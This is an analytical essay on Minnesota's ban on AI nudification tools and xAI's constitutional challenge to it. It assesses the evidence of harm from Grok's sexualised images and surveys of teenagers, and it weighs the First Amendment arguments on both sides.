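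When Governor Tim Walz signed the bill, he said it made clear that creating "fake, non-consensual intimate images is unacceptable", according to CBS News' *Minnesota Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law*. Sen. Erin Maye Quade, the Senate sponsor, told FOX 9 that the bill "simply requires" companies to have their nudification functions "turned off". That is a fair description for an app built to undress people, but Grok's nearest equivalent to such a function may be an entire image-editing feature that people also use for lawful edits.

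The victims who campaigned for the bill explained more clearly why the state should act before an image exists. RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026), a press release from the American organisation that runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, quotes one of them, Molly Kelley, as saying that "personal choice is an illusion". Kelley said parents can post fewer pictures and watch their children more closely, but neither precaution can reach "the phone in someone else's hand". She has removed every picture of her children from the internet and still worries that someone could photograph them in public.

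Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley, whom the same man had targeted, testified with Kelley to a House committee in February. For weeks, Guistolise had been afraid to leave her house. When she goes out to dinner, she still looks around and wonders who knows about the images. Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify the other women. She had never taken or exchanged a nude photo, according to testimony quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

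These women knew who had made the pictures, but that did not undo the damage. Their experience therefore supports regulating the tool even when the police could easily find the culprit.

Stefan Turkheimer, RAINN's vice president of public policy, said that nudification apps "allow for automated abuse" and that those who profit should be held to account. In January, RAINN had blamed the Grok images on xAI's "repeated failures to implement basic safeguards". That criticism supports legally requiring safeguards, a milder rule than strict liability.

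### What polls show

Polls suggest that most people would support a law against nudification tools, but they are weaker evidence of support for Minnesota's version. In the closest match, YouGov (2026) asked 5,357 adults in Great Britain on 13 January whether the law should stop AI firms from supplying tools meant for making intimate pictures of people who have not consented. At least 64% appear to have been in favour. Like HF 1606, the proposal was aimed at the supplier, but it covered only tools designed for making images without consent, and Grok is a general-purpose product.

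In another survey during the Grok scandal, YouGov found that 96% of Britons thought companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" images of children, and 87% said the same about images of adults. Those 87% may be willing to accept a ban with no exception for consent, or they may have been thinking of Grok's victims, who had not consented.

Ipsos (2026) found that Britons supported making it illegal to create non-consensual intimate images with AI, and its question gave "undressing them into swimwear" as an example. This helps defenders of Minnesota's law because it suggests that the public objects to unwanted swimsuit pictures as well as nudes. The poll does not show that people want to stop swimsuit pictures that the subject requested.

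American polls on the subject come from groups with a stake in the answer. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 975 voters in January 2024, after fake pornographic images of Taylor Swift spread online. AIPI's *Poll* found that 86% supported requiring companies to restrict their models to prevent their use for deepfake pornography. Two years later, FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, surveyed 1,000 Americans and found that 92% thought it at least somewhat important to protect free speech when regulating AI. About 72% were at least somewhat concerned that governments could use restrictions on AI content to suppress criticism of elected officials, although 48% had little or no concern about the effect on comedians' parodies.

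The majority answers to these questions are compatible. Most people seem to want companies to prevent abusive images and governments to respect free speech, and no pollster asked what they would give up if a law could not fully achieve both.

### The reply that the law is not limited to children

Defenders who begin their case with children invite the reply that CSAM is already illegal and that HF 1606 isn't limited to images of minors. Elizabeth Nolan Brown repeated that reply in Reason's *Minnesota's nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026). In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar joining the University of Minnesota, said that nobody disputes the state's power to regulate intimate images of children. He called the law's goal "noble and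 worthy" but thought xAI had strong arguments, the most important probably being the law's lack of a consent condition.

The Sussexes' statement and Ellison's title appeal to concern for children, which, as the reply shows, can't explain why the law covers adults. The victims' testimony can, because Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley were all adults, and a ban limited to minors would not have helped them. Such a ban would also be harder to apply, since a service often cannot tell from a photograph whether someone is 17 or 19. These are good reasons to protect adults who have not agreed to an image, but they do not explain why the law also covers adults who have agreed.

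The law's defenders reply that existing laws punish users after the harm is done. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office compared rules against spreading the images to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak. It also pointed out that existing laws were in force when xAI made more than 70,000 reports in 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of suspected CSAM.

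The state's lawyers found support in *Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case about free file-sharing software that people used to copy music and films illegally. The Court recognised that when many people misuse a product, pursuing its distributor may be the only practical option. But it held distributors liable for promoting illegal copying, not merely for supplying software that made it possible. The case therefore supports regulating the supplier and offers an example of a narrower rule based on what the supplier encouraged.

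The argument about timing is the defenders' best, because it explains why the state should regulate the tool as well as the people who misuse it. The state's lawyers tried to extend it to the whole ban by denying that nudification technology has "substantial or even any legitimate applications". That denial goes too far if the technology includes everything the statute covers, such as a preview of breast reconstruction for a patient.

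A more modest defence of the ban is that consent is hard to check, since a user could falsely claim to have permission. RAINN told legislators that, in one study, fewer than half of nudify apps asked about consent.

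## How strong is the evidence of harm to children?

There is good evidence that people use AI tools to make sexual images of real children, and surveys suggest that this has happened to a few percent of American teenagers. The evidence about Grok mostly concerns adults. By the most widely cited estimate, children appear in fewer than 1% of the sexualised images Grok made in the winter of 2025–26, and in a separate count, most of the people it showed in scanty clothing were women. These figures support regulating the tools to protect both children and adults, but they don't measure how many images were parodies or had the subject's consent.

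### The estimate of 3 million images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, and used an AI tool to help sort them. According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. CCDH then scaled these counts up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X in that period, so each sampled image represents about 231.

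Of the 12,995 sexualised images, 101 appeared to show a child, or about one in 129 (0.78%). That share is small, but the total was so large that, at the rate CCDH estimated, Grok made a sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The total of 3 million is more precise than the figure for children. With a random sample of this size, its 95% margin of error is only about 30,000 either way. The children's figure rests on just 101 images, so its range is proportionally much wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for images sorted wrongly, and software can easily mistake a young-looking adult for a 17-year-old. If it wrongly labelled one in a thousand sampled images as showing a child, about 20 of the 101 would be errors unless a person caught them.

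#### What counted as sexualised

CCDH's definition covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, people in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", and imagery of sexual fluids. The pictures that met it included one of a healthcare worker in uniform with white fluid between her legs and others of women wearing only dental floss or transparent tape, but an ordinary swimsuit picture would also have met it.

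The examples involving children were disturbing even when the children were not naked. A user had Grok turn a girl's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini, and another image showed six young girls in micro bikinis. Both were still on X on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample. A picture of a child in a swimsuit can meet CCDH's definition without being sexually explicit, so CCDH's figure is not a count of nude images or of CSAM.

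CCDH's definition is closer to Minnesota's, since swimwear usually shows the inner thigh, but CCDH did not check whether the person was identifiable or whether the picture showed an intimate part that the original photo did not. It also did not examine users' requests, so its estimate combines altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok made only from text descriptions. Some of the 3 million images would therefore fall outside the ban, but there is no way to tell how many from the estimate.

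It also does not give the number of victims, because one child could appear in dozens of images and one image could show several children. It does not include what people made privately in Grok's own app and on its website.

X limited image creation to paying users at the end of the period the estimate covers and added stronger restrictions the following week. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the app and website continued to make sexual content. The estimate is therefore good evidence of what happened when a company released an image editor with weak safeguards, but much weaker evidence of what Grok was doing in August, when Minnesota's ban took effect.

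#### Other counts of the same episode

Conger and colleagues, writing in The New York Times, used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual. They then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. Grok had posted 311,762 images of any kind in the previous nine days. For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

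AI Forensics, a European research nonprofit, collected a different 20,000 Grok images between 25 December and 1 January. It reported in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18, including some children under five. The 2% includes images that were not sexualised, so it is not directly comparable with CCDH's 0.5%.

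AI Forensics also examined the requests, which CCDH had not done. It found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men. These figures fit its conclusion that users were sexualising women's photos without their consent, although a reply does not prove that the person in the picture objected.

Estimates vary enormously depending on what researchers count. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. CCDH's estimate works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. The Copyleaks figure does not refute CCDH's, because it covers only one day near the start of the surge and the company called it conservative. But Copyleaks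 counted only images it judged nonconsensual, which is closer to what most people mean by abuse.

### How others repeated the estimate

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison's office repeated the estimate fairly in its news release of 4 September. The release quoted a report that Grok "is estimated" to have made 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that "appear to depict children". It kept both qualifications but did not name CCDH or explain that the definition of "sexualised" included swimwear. It also quoted Ellison as saying that people had used nudification apps to make CSAM, so a reader could easily assume that all 23,000 images were CSAM.

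The Minnesota Attorney General's Office had used stronger language in July, when its first court brief referred to the "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material that products like Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, produce. The office gave no number, and it could not have taken one from the estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

News organisations differed mainly in how certain they sounded about the children's ages. Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026) reported that the images "appeared to depict children", while Engadget's headline said they were "of children". This is mostly ordinary shortening, but it removes the doubt about age from a figure that depends on judging age from pictures.

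On 14 January, before CCDH published its estimate on 22 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked pictures of minors made by Grok, Mother Jones reported. His statement could be true even if all 101 of CCDH's images showed children, because a child in a bikini is not naked.

Other evidence is harder to reconcile with it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to remove it, reported that people had used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. According to an article that Ellison's office cited in court, xAI sued a Grok user in July over alleged AI-generated CSAM.

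### The percentages in Harry and Meghan's statement

The Office of Prince Harry and Meghan cited different figures in its statement supporting the ban. It said that 90–95% of online deepfakes are nonconsensual pornographic images and that around 90% depict women, crediting these numbers to "studies cited by the UN". It added that there were 550% more deepfake videos online in 2023 than in 2019, that 98% of deepfake videos are pornography, and that 99% of the people targeted are women.

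The figures appear to come from two companies' counts of videos. The 90–95% range matches Sensity's findings. Sensity had tracked deepfake videos since December 2018, and its numbers were circulating by early 2021. The other three figures match *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by Home Security Heroes, a website about security products. Home Security Heroes counted 95,820 deepfake videos online in 2023, compared with a 2019 count of about 14,700.

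The statement therefore applied a finding about videos to "images", but many nudification apps produce still pictures, which neither company measured. The 90–95% and 98% figures also describe much the same thing at different times, so the second adds little to the first.

All of these percentages except the 550% describe what deepfakes consist of, not how many people they harm. If only 100 deepfake videos existed and 98 were pornographic, the share would still be 98%. The 550% figure measures growth, but only up to two years before the Grok episode.

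None of the figures separates children from adults. The figures are good evidence that deepfake video has mainly been used to make pornography of women, which is a reason to protect women. They do not support the statement's title, which is about predators targeting children.

### Kelley's case and the lawsuits by minors

The case that led to the Minnesota bill involved adults. One man targeted about 80 women, including Molly Kelley. The case is better evidence than the large estimates in one important respect, because the victims are identified and have said they did not consent. It also shows that a few users can do a great deal of harm. But Kelley learned of the images about 18 months before the surge on X, so her experience supports regulating nudification tools in general more than it supports any claim about Grok.

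Similar things have happened to children at school. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudification app to make explicit images of more than 30 female classmates from their social media photos, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). The school suspended only one of the boys. In Louisiana, a middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making such images of her and her friends. These cases also predate the surge in Grok images or, as far as the account shows, did not involve Grok, but they are the sort of abuse the Minnesota bill's sponsors had in mind.

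Minors have also brought at least three lawsuits against xAI. Their claims are allegations:

- **The Tennessee teenagers:** Their class action, in federal court in northern California, was under way by March 2026. An amended complaint of 7 July had five child plaintiffs, who allege that someone used their photographs to make child pornography with Grok Imagine.
- **The Arkansas families:** Two families sued separately in federal court in Arkansas, on 23 and 29 July, alleging that someone used Grok to make child pornography of their daughters, who are under 15.

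The cases were still too early to establish what xAI's software had done when Ellison's office described them to the Minnesota court on 31 July. The culprit in the class action may have used another company's app, as the earlier news report suggested. If so, xAI's model would still have made the images, but Grok's own filters may not have been involved.

The office also told the court that SpaceX, xAI's owner, had set aside more than half a billion dollars for potential losses from these and other claims. Setting the money aside shows that the company takes the legal risk seriously, but it is not an admission that the allegations are true.

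### What teenagers report

Surveys are the best available evidence of how common the problem is among children because they cover all nudification tools, not just Grok. But their results differ by a factor of nine.

Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation, surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 between 12 November and 1 December 2025. It asked only the 657 teenagers about deepfake nudes, which it defined as realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) reports that 4% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 2% said they had made one of someone else. It also reports that 7% had seen a deepfake nude of another minor, and 13% were not sure whether they had.

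Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,314 teenagers at about the same time. It asked about AI-generated sexual content more broadly, including pictures of people in suggestive clothing and of fictional characters. It found that 44% had seen such content and 8% had made it. Of those who had seen it, 11% had seen content showing themselves, which is about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed. This is close to Thorn's 4%, although some of the 5% may have made those pictures themselves.

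A third survey found much higher rates. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 55.3% had used nudification tools to create at least one image. In the same survey, 36.3% said someone had made a nonconsensual image of them, and 33.2% said someone had shared one.

| Survey | Teenagers asked | Victims | Makers |
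|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 657 | 4% | 2% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 | About 5% had seen AI sexual content of themselves | 8%, including images of fictional people |
| Steel | 557 | 36.3% | 55.3% |

In a class of 25, Thorn's figure would mean one victim and Steel's would mean nine. The lower figures are more plausible, because it would be strange if 55% of teenagers had made nudified images when only 44% had seen AI-generated sexual content of any kind, including cartoons and images of strangers. Steel described the study as exploratory, and differences in wording or recruitment may explain some of the gap. Other researchers need to reproduce the result before anyone uses it as a typical rate.

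The lower figures have problems too. Thorn and Common Sense Media both recruited from panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and parents had to give permission. Some victims don't know that an image exists, and others may not want to report it. But 4% of 657 is only about 26 teenagers, so a few careless or joking answers could noticeably change the result. In Thorn's survey, 5% of boys and 2% of girls said that they were victims, which doesn't fit the usual picture of boys victimising girls. In Common Sense Media's survey, by contrast, 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI sexual content.

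It is also hard to say whether the problem is growing. An earlier survey, Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), found that 6% of teenagers had been victims and 10% personally knew a victim. The later figure of 4% may reflect a different sample rather than a real decline.

Even so, these rates would be alarming if they held nationally. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so 4% would be more than 800,000 teenagers. The surveys make a better child-safety case than the 23,000 Grok images, because they concern real people and pictures that teenagers themselves recognised as deepfake nudes. But they are not evidence against Grok in particular, because Thorn and Common Sense Media finished them before Grok's surge began, and in Thorn's survey only 8% of the children who had used an AI chatbot had used Grok.

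### What the hotlines found

Rep. Jess Hanson blamed nudification for a 26,000% surge in CSAM. That figure almost certainly comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026), which reported that the foundation's analysts found 3,440 realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, an increase of 26,362%.

The increase in AI-generated videos is real and disturbing, but it isn't an increase in child sexual abuse material as a whole, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) did not attribute it to nudification tools. The percentage increase is large partly because the starting number was small. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* gives a final 2025 count of 3,443 AI videos among 63,682 criminal videos, or about 5%.

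The IWF put 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe category under British law, which includes rape and sexual torture, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that did not involve AI. Many of the AI-generated videos showed real, recognisable children. Offenders may have made some of them with tools that Minnesota's ban would cover and others with specialised software, which the ban exempts because it requires skill. The IWF's numbers show that AI-generated abuse is getting worse, but not how much of it HF 1606 could prevent.

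The 70,000 reports that xAI sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the IWF's American equivalent, are also hard to interpret. They concern suspected material, and the total doesn't show how many involved images that Grok had made. A company that searches more thoroughly for abuse will also report more of it.

### Parody and consensual images

AI Forensics came closest to measuring the political images at issue in xAI's lawsuit. About 6% of the images in its sample showed public figures. It identified more than 350 of these people, and about a third were politicians. If Grok's users were making political satire, some of it is probably among those images.

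But some pictures of politicians look much more like sexual harassment than like satire or commentary on their policies. CCDH's sample included an image of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. The British lawmaker who sued xAI says users made fake images of her being drugged with chloroform and prepared for sexual assault.

The same data include pictures that their subjects did not mind. Interest in Grok's editing feature surged on 31 December after Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. That picture would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition if it looked photorealistic, even though he was evidently happy for people to see it. The 3 million images probably include other jokes and pictures that users requested of themselves, as well as a great many that humiliated people who had never consented.

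xAI has offered no figures on lawful images, as Ellison's office complained, but the figures that supporters of the ban cite don't cover them either. Researchers could partly fill this gap because users made their requests to Grok publicly on X. They could take a sample like CCDH's and record whether each user had asked for a picture of themselves, whether the picture showed a public figure, and whether it looked real.

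## Does the free-speech argument succeed in constitutional law?

xAI is probably right that the ban restricts speech because of what a picture shows, and that it restricts more speech than Minnesota needs to. The company's weak point is the remedy it wants. It has asked the court to block the entire law, including its application to fake nudes of schoolchildren, but has offered almost no evidence of how much lawful expression the law would stop. A court could therefore accept much of xAI's argument and still leave most of the ban in force.

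### Does the ban regulate speech or a product?

A court first asks whether a law restricts speech, because states have much more freedom to regulate products and conduct. xAI argues that a law against providing a tool restricts the pictures people make with it. It relies on Supreme Court cases in which a newspaper challenged a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, political candidates challenged limits on campaign money, and door-to-door preachers challenged a licence fee. The Court protected people who needed paper or money to speak, even though neither is itself speech.

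The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in its August brief that the newspaper, the candidates and the preachers were speaking for themselves, whereas xAI only supplies a tool. It compared the ban to the federal law against selling software that breaks the digital locks on copyrighted works. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to that law in 2024, reasoning that selling such software is no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who break into bookstores. The office also cited a 2026 ruling on computer code for 3D-printed guns and a 2025 decision that treated a chatbot app as a product in a liability lawsuit.

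The lock-pick comparison is imperfect because a lock pick gives someone access to books that already exist, while Grok makes a new picture. A law against lock picks also applies regardless of what the books contain, but nobody can tell whether xAI has broken Minnesota's law without looking at the picture.

In 2019 the Eighth Circuit also rejected Minnesota's argument that its anti-discrimination law regulated only the business conduct of a couple who wanted to make wedding videos for paying customers. It held that making the videos would be speech. Videographers make creative decisions that an image generator arguably does not, so xAI can't rely on that ruling alone. But the ruling makes it harder for Minnesota to argue that producing pictures to order is only a commercial service.

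The state has also described Grok inconsistently. In an essay, Ellison accused xAI of "manufacturing" abuse, which treats the company as the maker of the images. In a court brief, his office argued that helping users to generate content "is all that Grok Imagine does", but also that Grok disseminates a nudified image by delivering it to the user. xAI looks rather like a publisher if it makes and delivers the images, while the ban restricts users' speech if they are the ones making them.

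#### Can xAI speak for its users?

The state argues that xAI has no right to sue on its users' behalf. Even in an overbreadth case, a plaintiff's interests must be close enough to those of the absent speakers that it will argue their case vigorously, and xAI bans users who nudify people. The Attorney General's Office later asked the court to dismiss the whole lawsuit, partly for this reason, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

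The state's argument that xAI's interests conflict with its users' is convincing when a user wants to undress a classmate, since xAI says it opposes that. It is much less convincing when a user wants a shirtless caricature of a senator, because xAI and that user both want Grok to make the picture. The state claims a conflict there only because the statute defines "nudify" more broadly than the word's ordinary meaning.

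xAI would have a better claim to represent those users if it showed that Grok still makes the pictures they want. If the restrictions it announced in January already stop Grok from putting a consenting adult in a swimsuit, Minnesota's ban takes little from that user that xAI had not already taken.

### Is the ban content-based?

HF 1606 seems to be content-based under the test the Supreme Court set out in a 2015 case about church signs. If someone uploads a photo of a man in a suit and asks an AI service for a realistic edit, the service may add a hat but may not expose his buttocks. Only the content of the resulting picture differs between the two edits.

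The state argues that the legislature wanted to prevent victimisation, not suppress ideas, and that nudity is not inherently expressive. It points out that the law treats nudified images of politicians and pop stars alike. It also relies on cases in which courts let cities restrict strip clubs to reduce crime and other "secondary effects" in the neighbourhood.

The point about politicians and pop stars shows that the law doesn't favor a viewpoint, but a law can be content-based without favoring one. The strip-club cases are also a poor fit, because crime near a club is a side effect of the business, while the injury from a nudified image comes from what the picture shows. In the church-sign case, the Court also held that a good motive does not make a law content-neutral if the law distinguishes between kinds of content on its face.

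The state's best authority is a 2022 Supreme Court decision about billboards in Austin, Texas. The city had different rules for signs depending on whether they advertised something on the same site or elsewhere. The Court held that the rules were content-neutral even though an official had to read a sign to apply them. Minnesota can therefore argue that its law is not content-based just because a court has to look at a picture to apply it. But Austin's officials read a sign to determine where the thing it advertised was located, whereas a Minnesota court would examine a picture to see whether it showed a forbidden subject.

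If the ban restricts speech, it is probably content-based and therefore subject to strict scrutiny. This would weaken the state's argument that people can use Photoshop or a camera instead of Grok, because having other good ways to communicate matters less under strict scrutiny than under intermediate scrutiny.

### What *Casillas* requires

Since xAI largely concedes that the state has a compelling interest, the outcome under strict scrutiny depends on whether the ban is narrowly tailored. The closest Minnesota precedent is *State of Minnesota vs. Michael Anthony Casillas* (2020), in which the state Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent.

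Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's login details to get into her online accounts, where he found a photo and a video of her having sex with another man. He threatened to share them, then sent the video to 44 people and posted it online. The trial court found him guilty and sentenced him to 23 months in prison. The state court of appeals held that the law was overbroad, but the state supreme court reversed.

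The state first argued that the First Amendment did not protect these images. It asked the court to recognise "substantial invasions of privacy" as a new category of unprotected speech, and argued that the images also fell into existing categories such as obscenity and child pornography. The court rejected both arguments. It gave the example of a man who sends a woman a nude photo after a date and asks her not to share it. If she shares it anyway, she breaks the law, but the photo is neither obscene nor child pornography, so it is still protected speech.

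The law survived because it passed strict scrutiny. The court found that the state had a compelling interest in preventing severe harm to victims, some of whom had lost jobs, developed post-traumatic stress disorder or killed themselves. The table compares HF 1606 with the features that the court said made the law narrow enough, and with a point from a footnote about other states' laws.

| Feature | Law on sharing private sexual images | HF 1606 |
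|---|---|---|
| What the image shows | A sexual act, genitals, pubic area, anus or a woman's nipple | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast |
| Identifiable person | Required | Required |
| Privacy | The person reasonably expected privacy | No such condition, but the original must not have shown the body part |
| Intent | The defendant shared the image intentionally | No condition |
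| Consent | The defendant knew, or should have known, that the person did not consent | Irrelevant |
| Exemptions | Seven, covering matters such as medicine, education and the public interest | One, for tools that require human skill |
| Subject matter | Private images only | Public figures as well as private people |
| Similar laws | 46 other states had one | First of its kind |

HF 1606 matches the earlier law only in requiring an identifiable person. But it adds a realism condition, so the state can fairly say that the new law has a safeguard the earlier one lacks.

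The most serious difference is that HF 1606 applies even when the person depicted consents. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the earlier law was easy to comply with because anyone who wanted to share an image could "simply ask permission". An AI company may find it harder than an ex-boyfriend would to check whether permission is genuine, but the state could respond by demanding good evidence of consent rather than ignoring consent altogether.

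HF 1606's inclusion of public figures also matters, because the court stressed that the earlier law covered only private speech, which gets less protection than speech about public affairs. A realistic AI picture of a shirtless governor can be political commentary, even if it is crude. The earlier law had seven exemptions that kept it from reaching most speech of public value. HF 1606 relies on its realism condition to protect such speech, but that condition doesn't protect satire that looks real.

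The state can't avoid these problems by pointing out that HF 1606 is a civil law. Casillas argued that the legislature should have used civil remedies instead of criminal penalties. The court replied that the constitutional limits are the same for both. It quoted a Vermont ruling that "steep civil damages can chill speech even more" than the threat of prosecution, a concern that applies to HF 1606 because its maximum penalty is steep.

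The novelty of the ban is a weaker objection, because some state has to be the first to respond to a new technology. The US Supreme Court did once express concern about the tailoring of a Massachusetts law partly because no other state had one like it, and the Minnesota court noted that the private-images law did not have that problem.

#### How Masnick used the case

In his Techdirt article of 30 July, Masnick relied on this comparison to call HF 1606 "pretty clearly unconstitutional". In his view, the two limits of consent and intent kept the earlier law from covering a vast amount of protected speech, and Minnesota's legislators should have known from *Casillas* what a new law needed. He thought a narrow law against AI-generated CSAM might have survived.

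The comparison is sound, but it doesn't quite prove the conclusion. The court listed features that together were enough to save the earlier law. It didn't say that a law without one of them would fail, so Masnick overstated the ruling when he wrote that the court had made clear that the earlier law went right up to the constitutional line. The court also wasn't considering a law about tools, and federal judges don't have to follow a state court's reading of the First Amendment. Still, HF 1606 lacks several of the features, so a court that applied the same reasoning would probably find it too broad.

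#### The state's answer

In the state's August brief, Minnesota Attorney General Ellison's office cited *Casillas* to support its claim that nonconsensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected", but did not compare the two laws feature by feature. The court in *Casillas* held nearly the opposite of what the office claimed. Ellison's office was among the lawyers who argued in that case that the images were unprotected, and they lost on that point.

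The two laws restrict different things. The earlier law prohibits sharing an image, however someone made it. HF 1606 restricts only the automatic tool, so people can still make the same image with a brush or manual software. That makes HF 1606 milder for a skilled artist, but it may be harsher for everyone else, because it blocks the image before they can decide whether to share it.

The office also called the ban "targeted blocking", since xAI can switch off one feature and leave the rest of Grok running. The phrase comes from a 2000 Supreme Court case about sexual programmes on cable television. Congress had required cable companies either to scramble the channels completely or to show them only at night. The Court struck down the requirement because the companies could instead block a channel in any home that asked, which was less restrictive because it let each household choose. Minnesota's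 ban gives users no such choice, so the case helps xAI more than the state.

The state has a stronger argument that existing laws come too late. But xAI can accept that the state may regulate the tool and still object to the rule Minnesota chose. The state therefore has to justify leaving out consent and knowledge conditions, and it says much less about that in its brief.

### What xAI must show to strike down the whole law

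xAI has challenged HF 1606 in two ways. Its facial challenge asks the court to block the law altogether, and its as-applied challenge asks the court to stop the state from applying it to xAI unconstitutionally. The state dismisses the second because nobody has yet applied the law to the company. Most of the argument has therefore been about the first.

A facial challenge under the First Amendment succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In a 2024 case about social media laws, the Supreme Court told lower courts to work out the full range of a law's applications, decide which are unconstitutional, and compare them with the rest.

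The state says that three kinds of image are plainly on the constitutional side:

- **Child pornography:** The state cites a 1982 Supreme Court decision about images of real child abuse. AI images are less straightforward, because the software may make one without anyone abusing a child. But in 2014 the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had pasted a girl's face onto a picture of adults having sex. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the prosecution passed.
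- **Obscenity:** States may ban obscene images, but nudity alone does not make an image obscene. The picture must appeal to a shameful interest in sex, be patently offensive and lack serious value. Many nudified images would meet this test, and a plain swimsuit picture would not.
- **Nonconsensual sexual images:** The state is wrong to call these unprotected, but that mistake may not matter much here. *Casillas* shows that a state can sometimes punish people for protected speech if its law is narrow enough, so Minnesota could probably penalise a company that knowingly made fake nudes of people who had not consented.

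These groups probably account for a large share of what HF 1606 would stop. xAI's own complaint helps the state here. Besides the 70,000 reports of suspected CSAM, it listed 50,000 suspended accounts and 244 arrests, all in 2026, though not all of that involved nudified images. According to the Attorney General's Office, xAI described the lawful images at risk only with words like "many" and "wide range." It supported its request for an injunction with one declaration and a copy of one policy.

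Some of xAI's examples, such as colouring pages and candle advertisements, don't belong in the comparison because the law plainly allows them. Better examples would be pictures that the law forbids but the Constitution protects, such as realistic political satire and edits that adults request of their own bodies. xAI is better placed than anyone to count such pictures because it knows what its users ask for.

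Meeting this burden is the hardest part of the case for xAI, and recent rulings also favour the state. The Attorney General's Office cited two 2026 decisions in which the Eighth Circuit found that challengers to Iowa laws had not met the burden at an early stage.

xAI tries to avoid this problem by putting strict scrutiny first. In *Casillas*, the Minnesota Supreme Court said that courts should do this when a challenger argues both that a law fails strict scrutiny and that it is overbroad, because a law that passes strict scrutiny can't be overbroad. The court admitted that the relationship between the two tests is unclear, and it did not have to decide what happens when a law fails strict scrutiny but has many constitutional applications. xAI would argue that such a law must be struck down, while Minnesota would argue that the company must still compare the law's unconstitutional applications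 with its constitutional ones.

### Can a state punish speech without proof of fault?

Courts are often suspicious of strict liability when a law punishes people for distributing speech, even if the speech itself has no protection.

The classic example is a 1959 Supreme Court case about a Los Angeles bookseller. A local ordinance made it a crime to keep an obscene book in a shop, whether or not the seller knew what was in it. The Court accepted that the city could ban obscene books, but it overturned the conviction. It reasoned that a bookseller who faced that risk would sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. In later cases, the Court also required some degree of fault before a newspaper could owe damages for a false statement or a state could convict someone of making threats.

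An AI company faces a similar incentive. Suppose users ask a service for a million unlawful edits and its filters block 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 images could bring penalties of up to $500 million. Stricter filters would miss fewer unlawful edits, but they would also block more beach photos, medical images and political jokes. xAI can therefore agree that Minnesota may ban fake nudes of children, which are among the state's strongest examples, and still argue that the state may not punish a company for an image its filters missed despite every reasonable precaution.

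The bookseller comparison is imperfect because a bookseller can't read every book in the shop, whereas xAI's software makes every image and can examine it before delivery. That makes the company more like a producer than a seller, and courts have been stricter with producers. They have allowed convictions for producing child pornography without proof that the defendant knew the child's age, partly because a producer meets the child and can check. But xAI never meets the person in the photo and has only the picture and whatever the user says about it.

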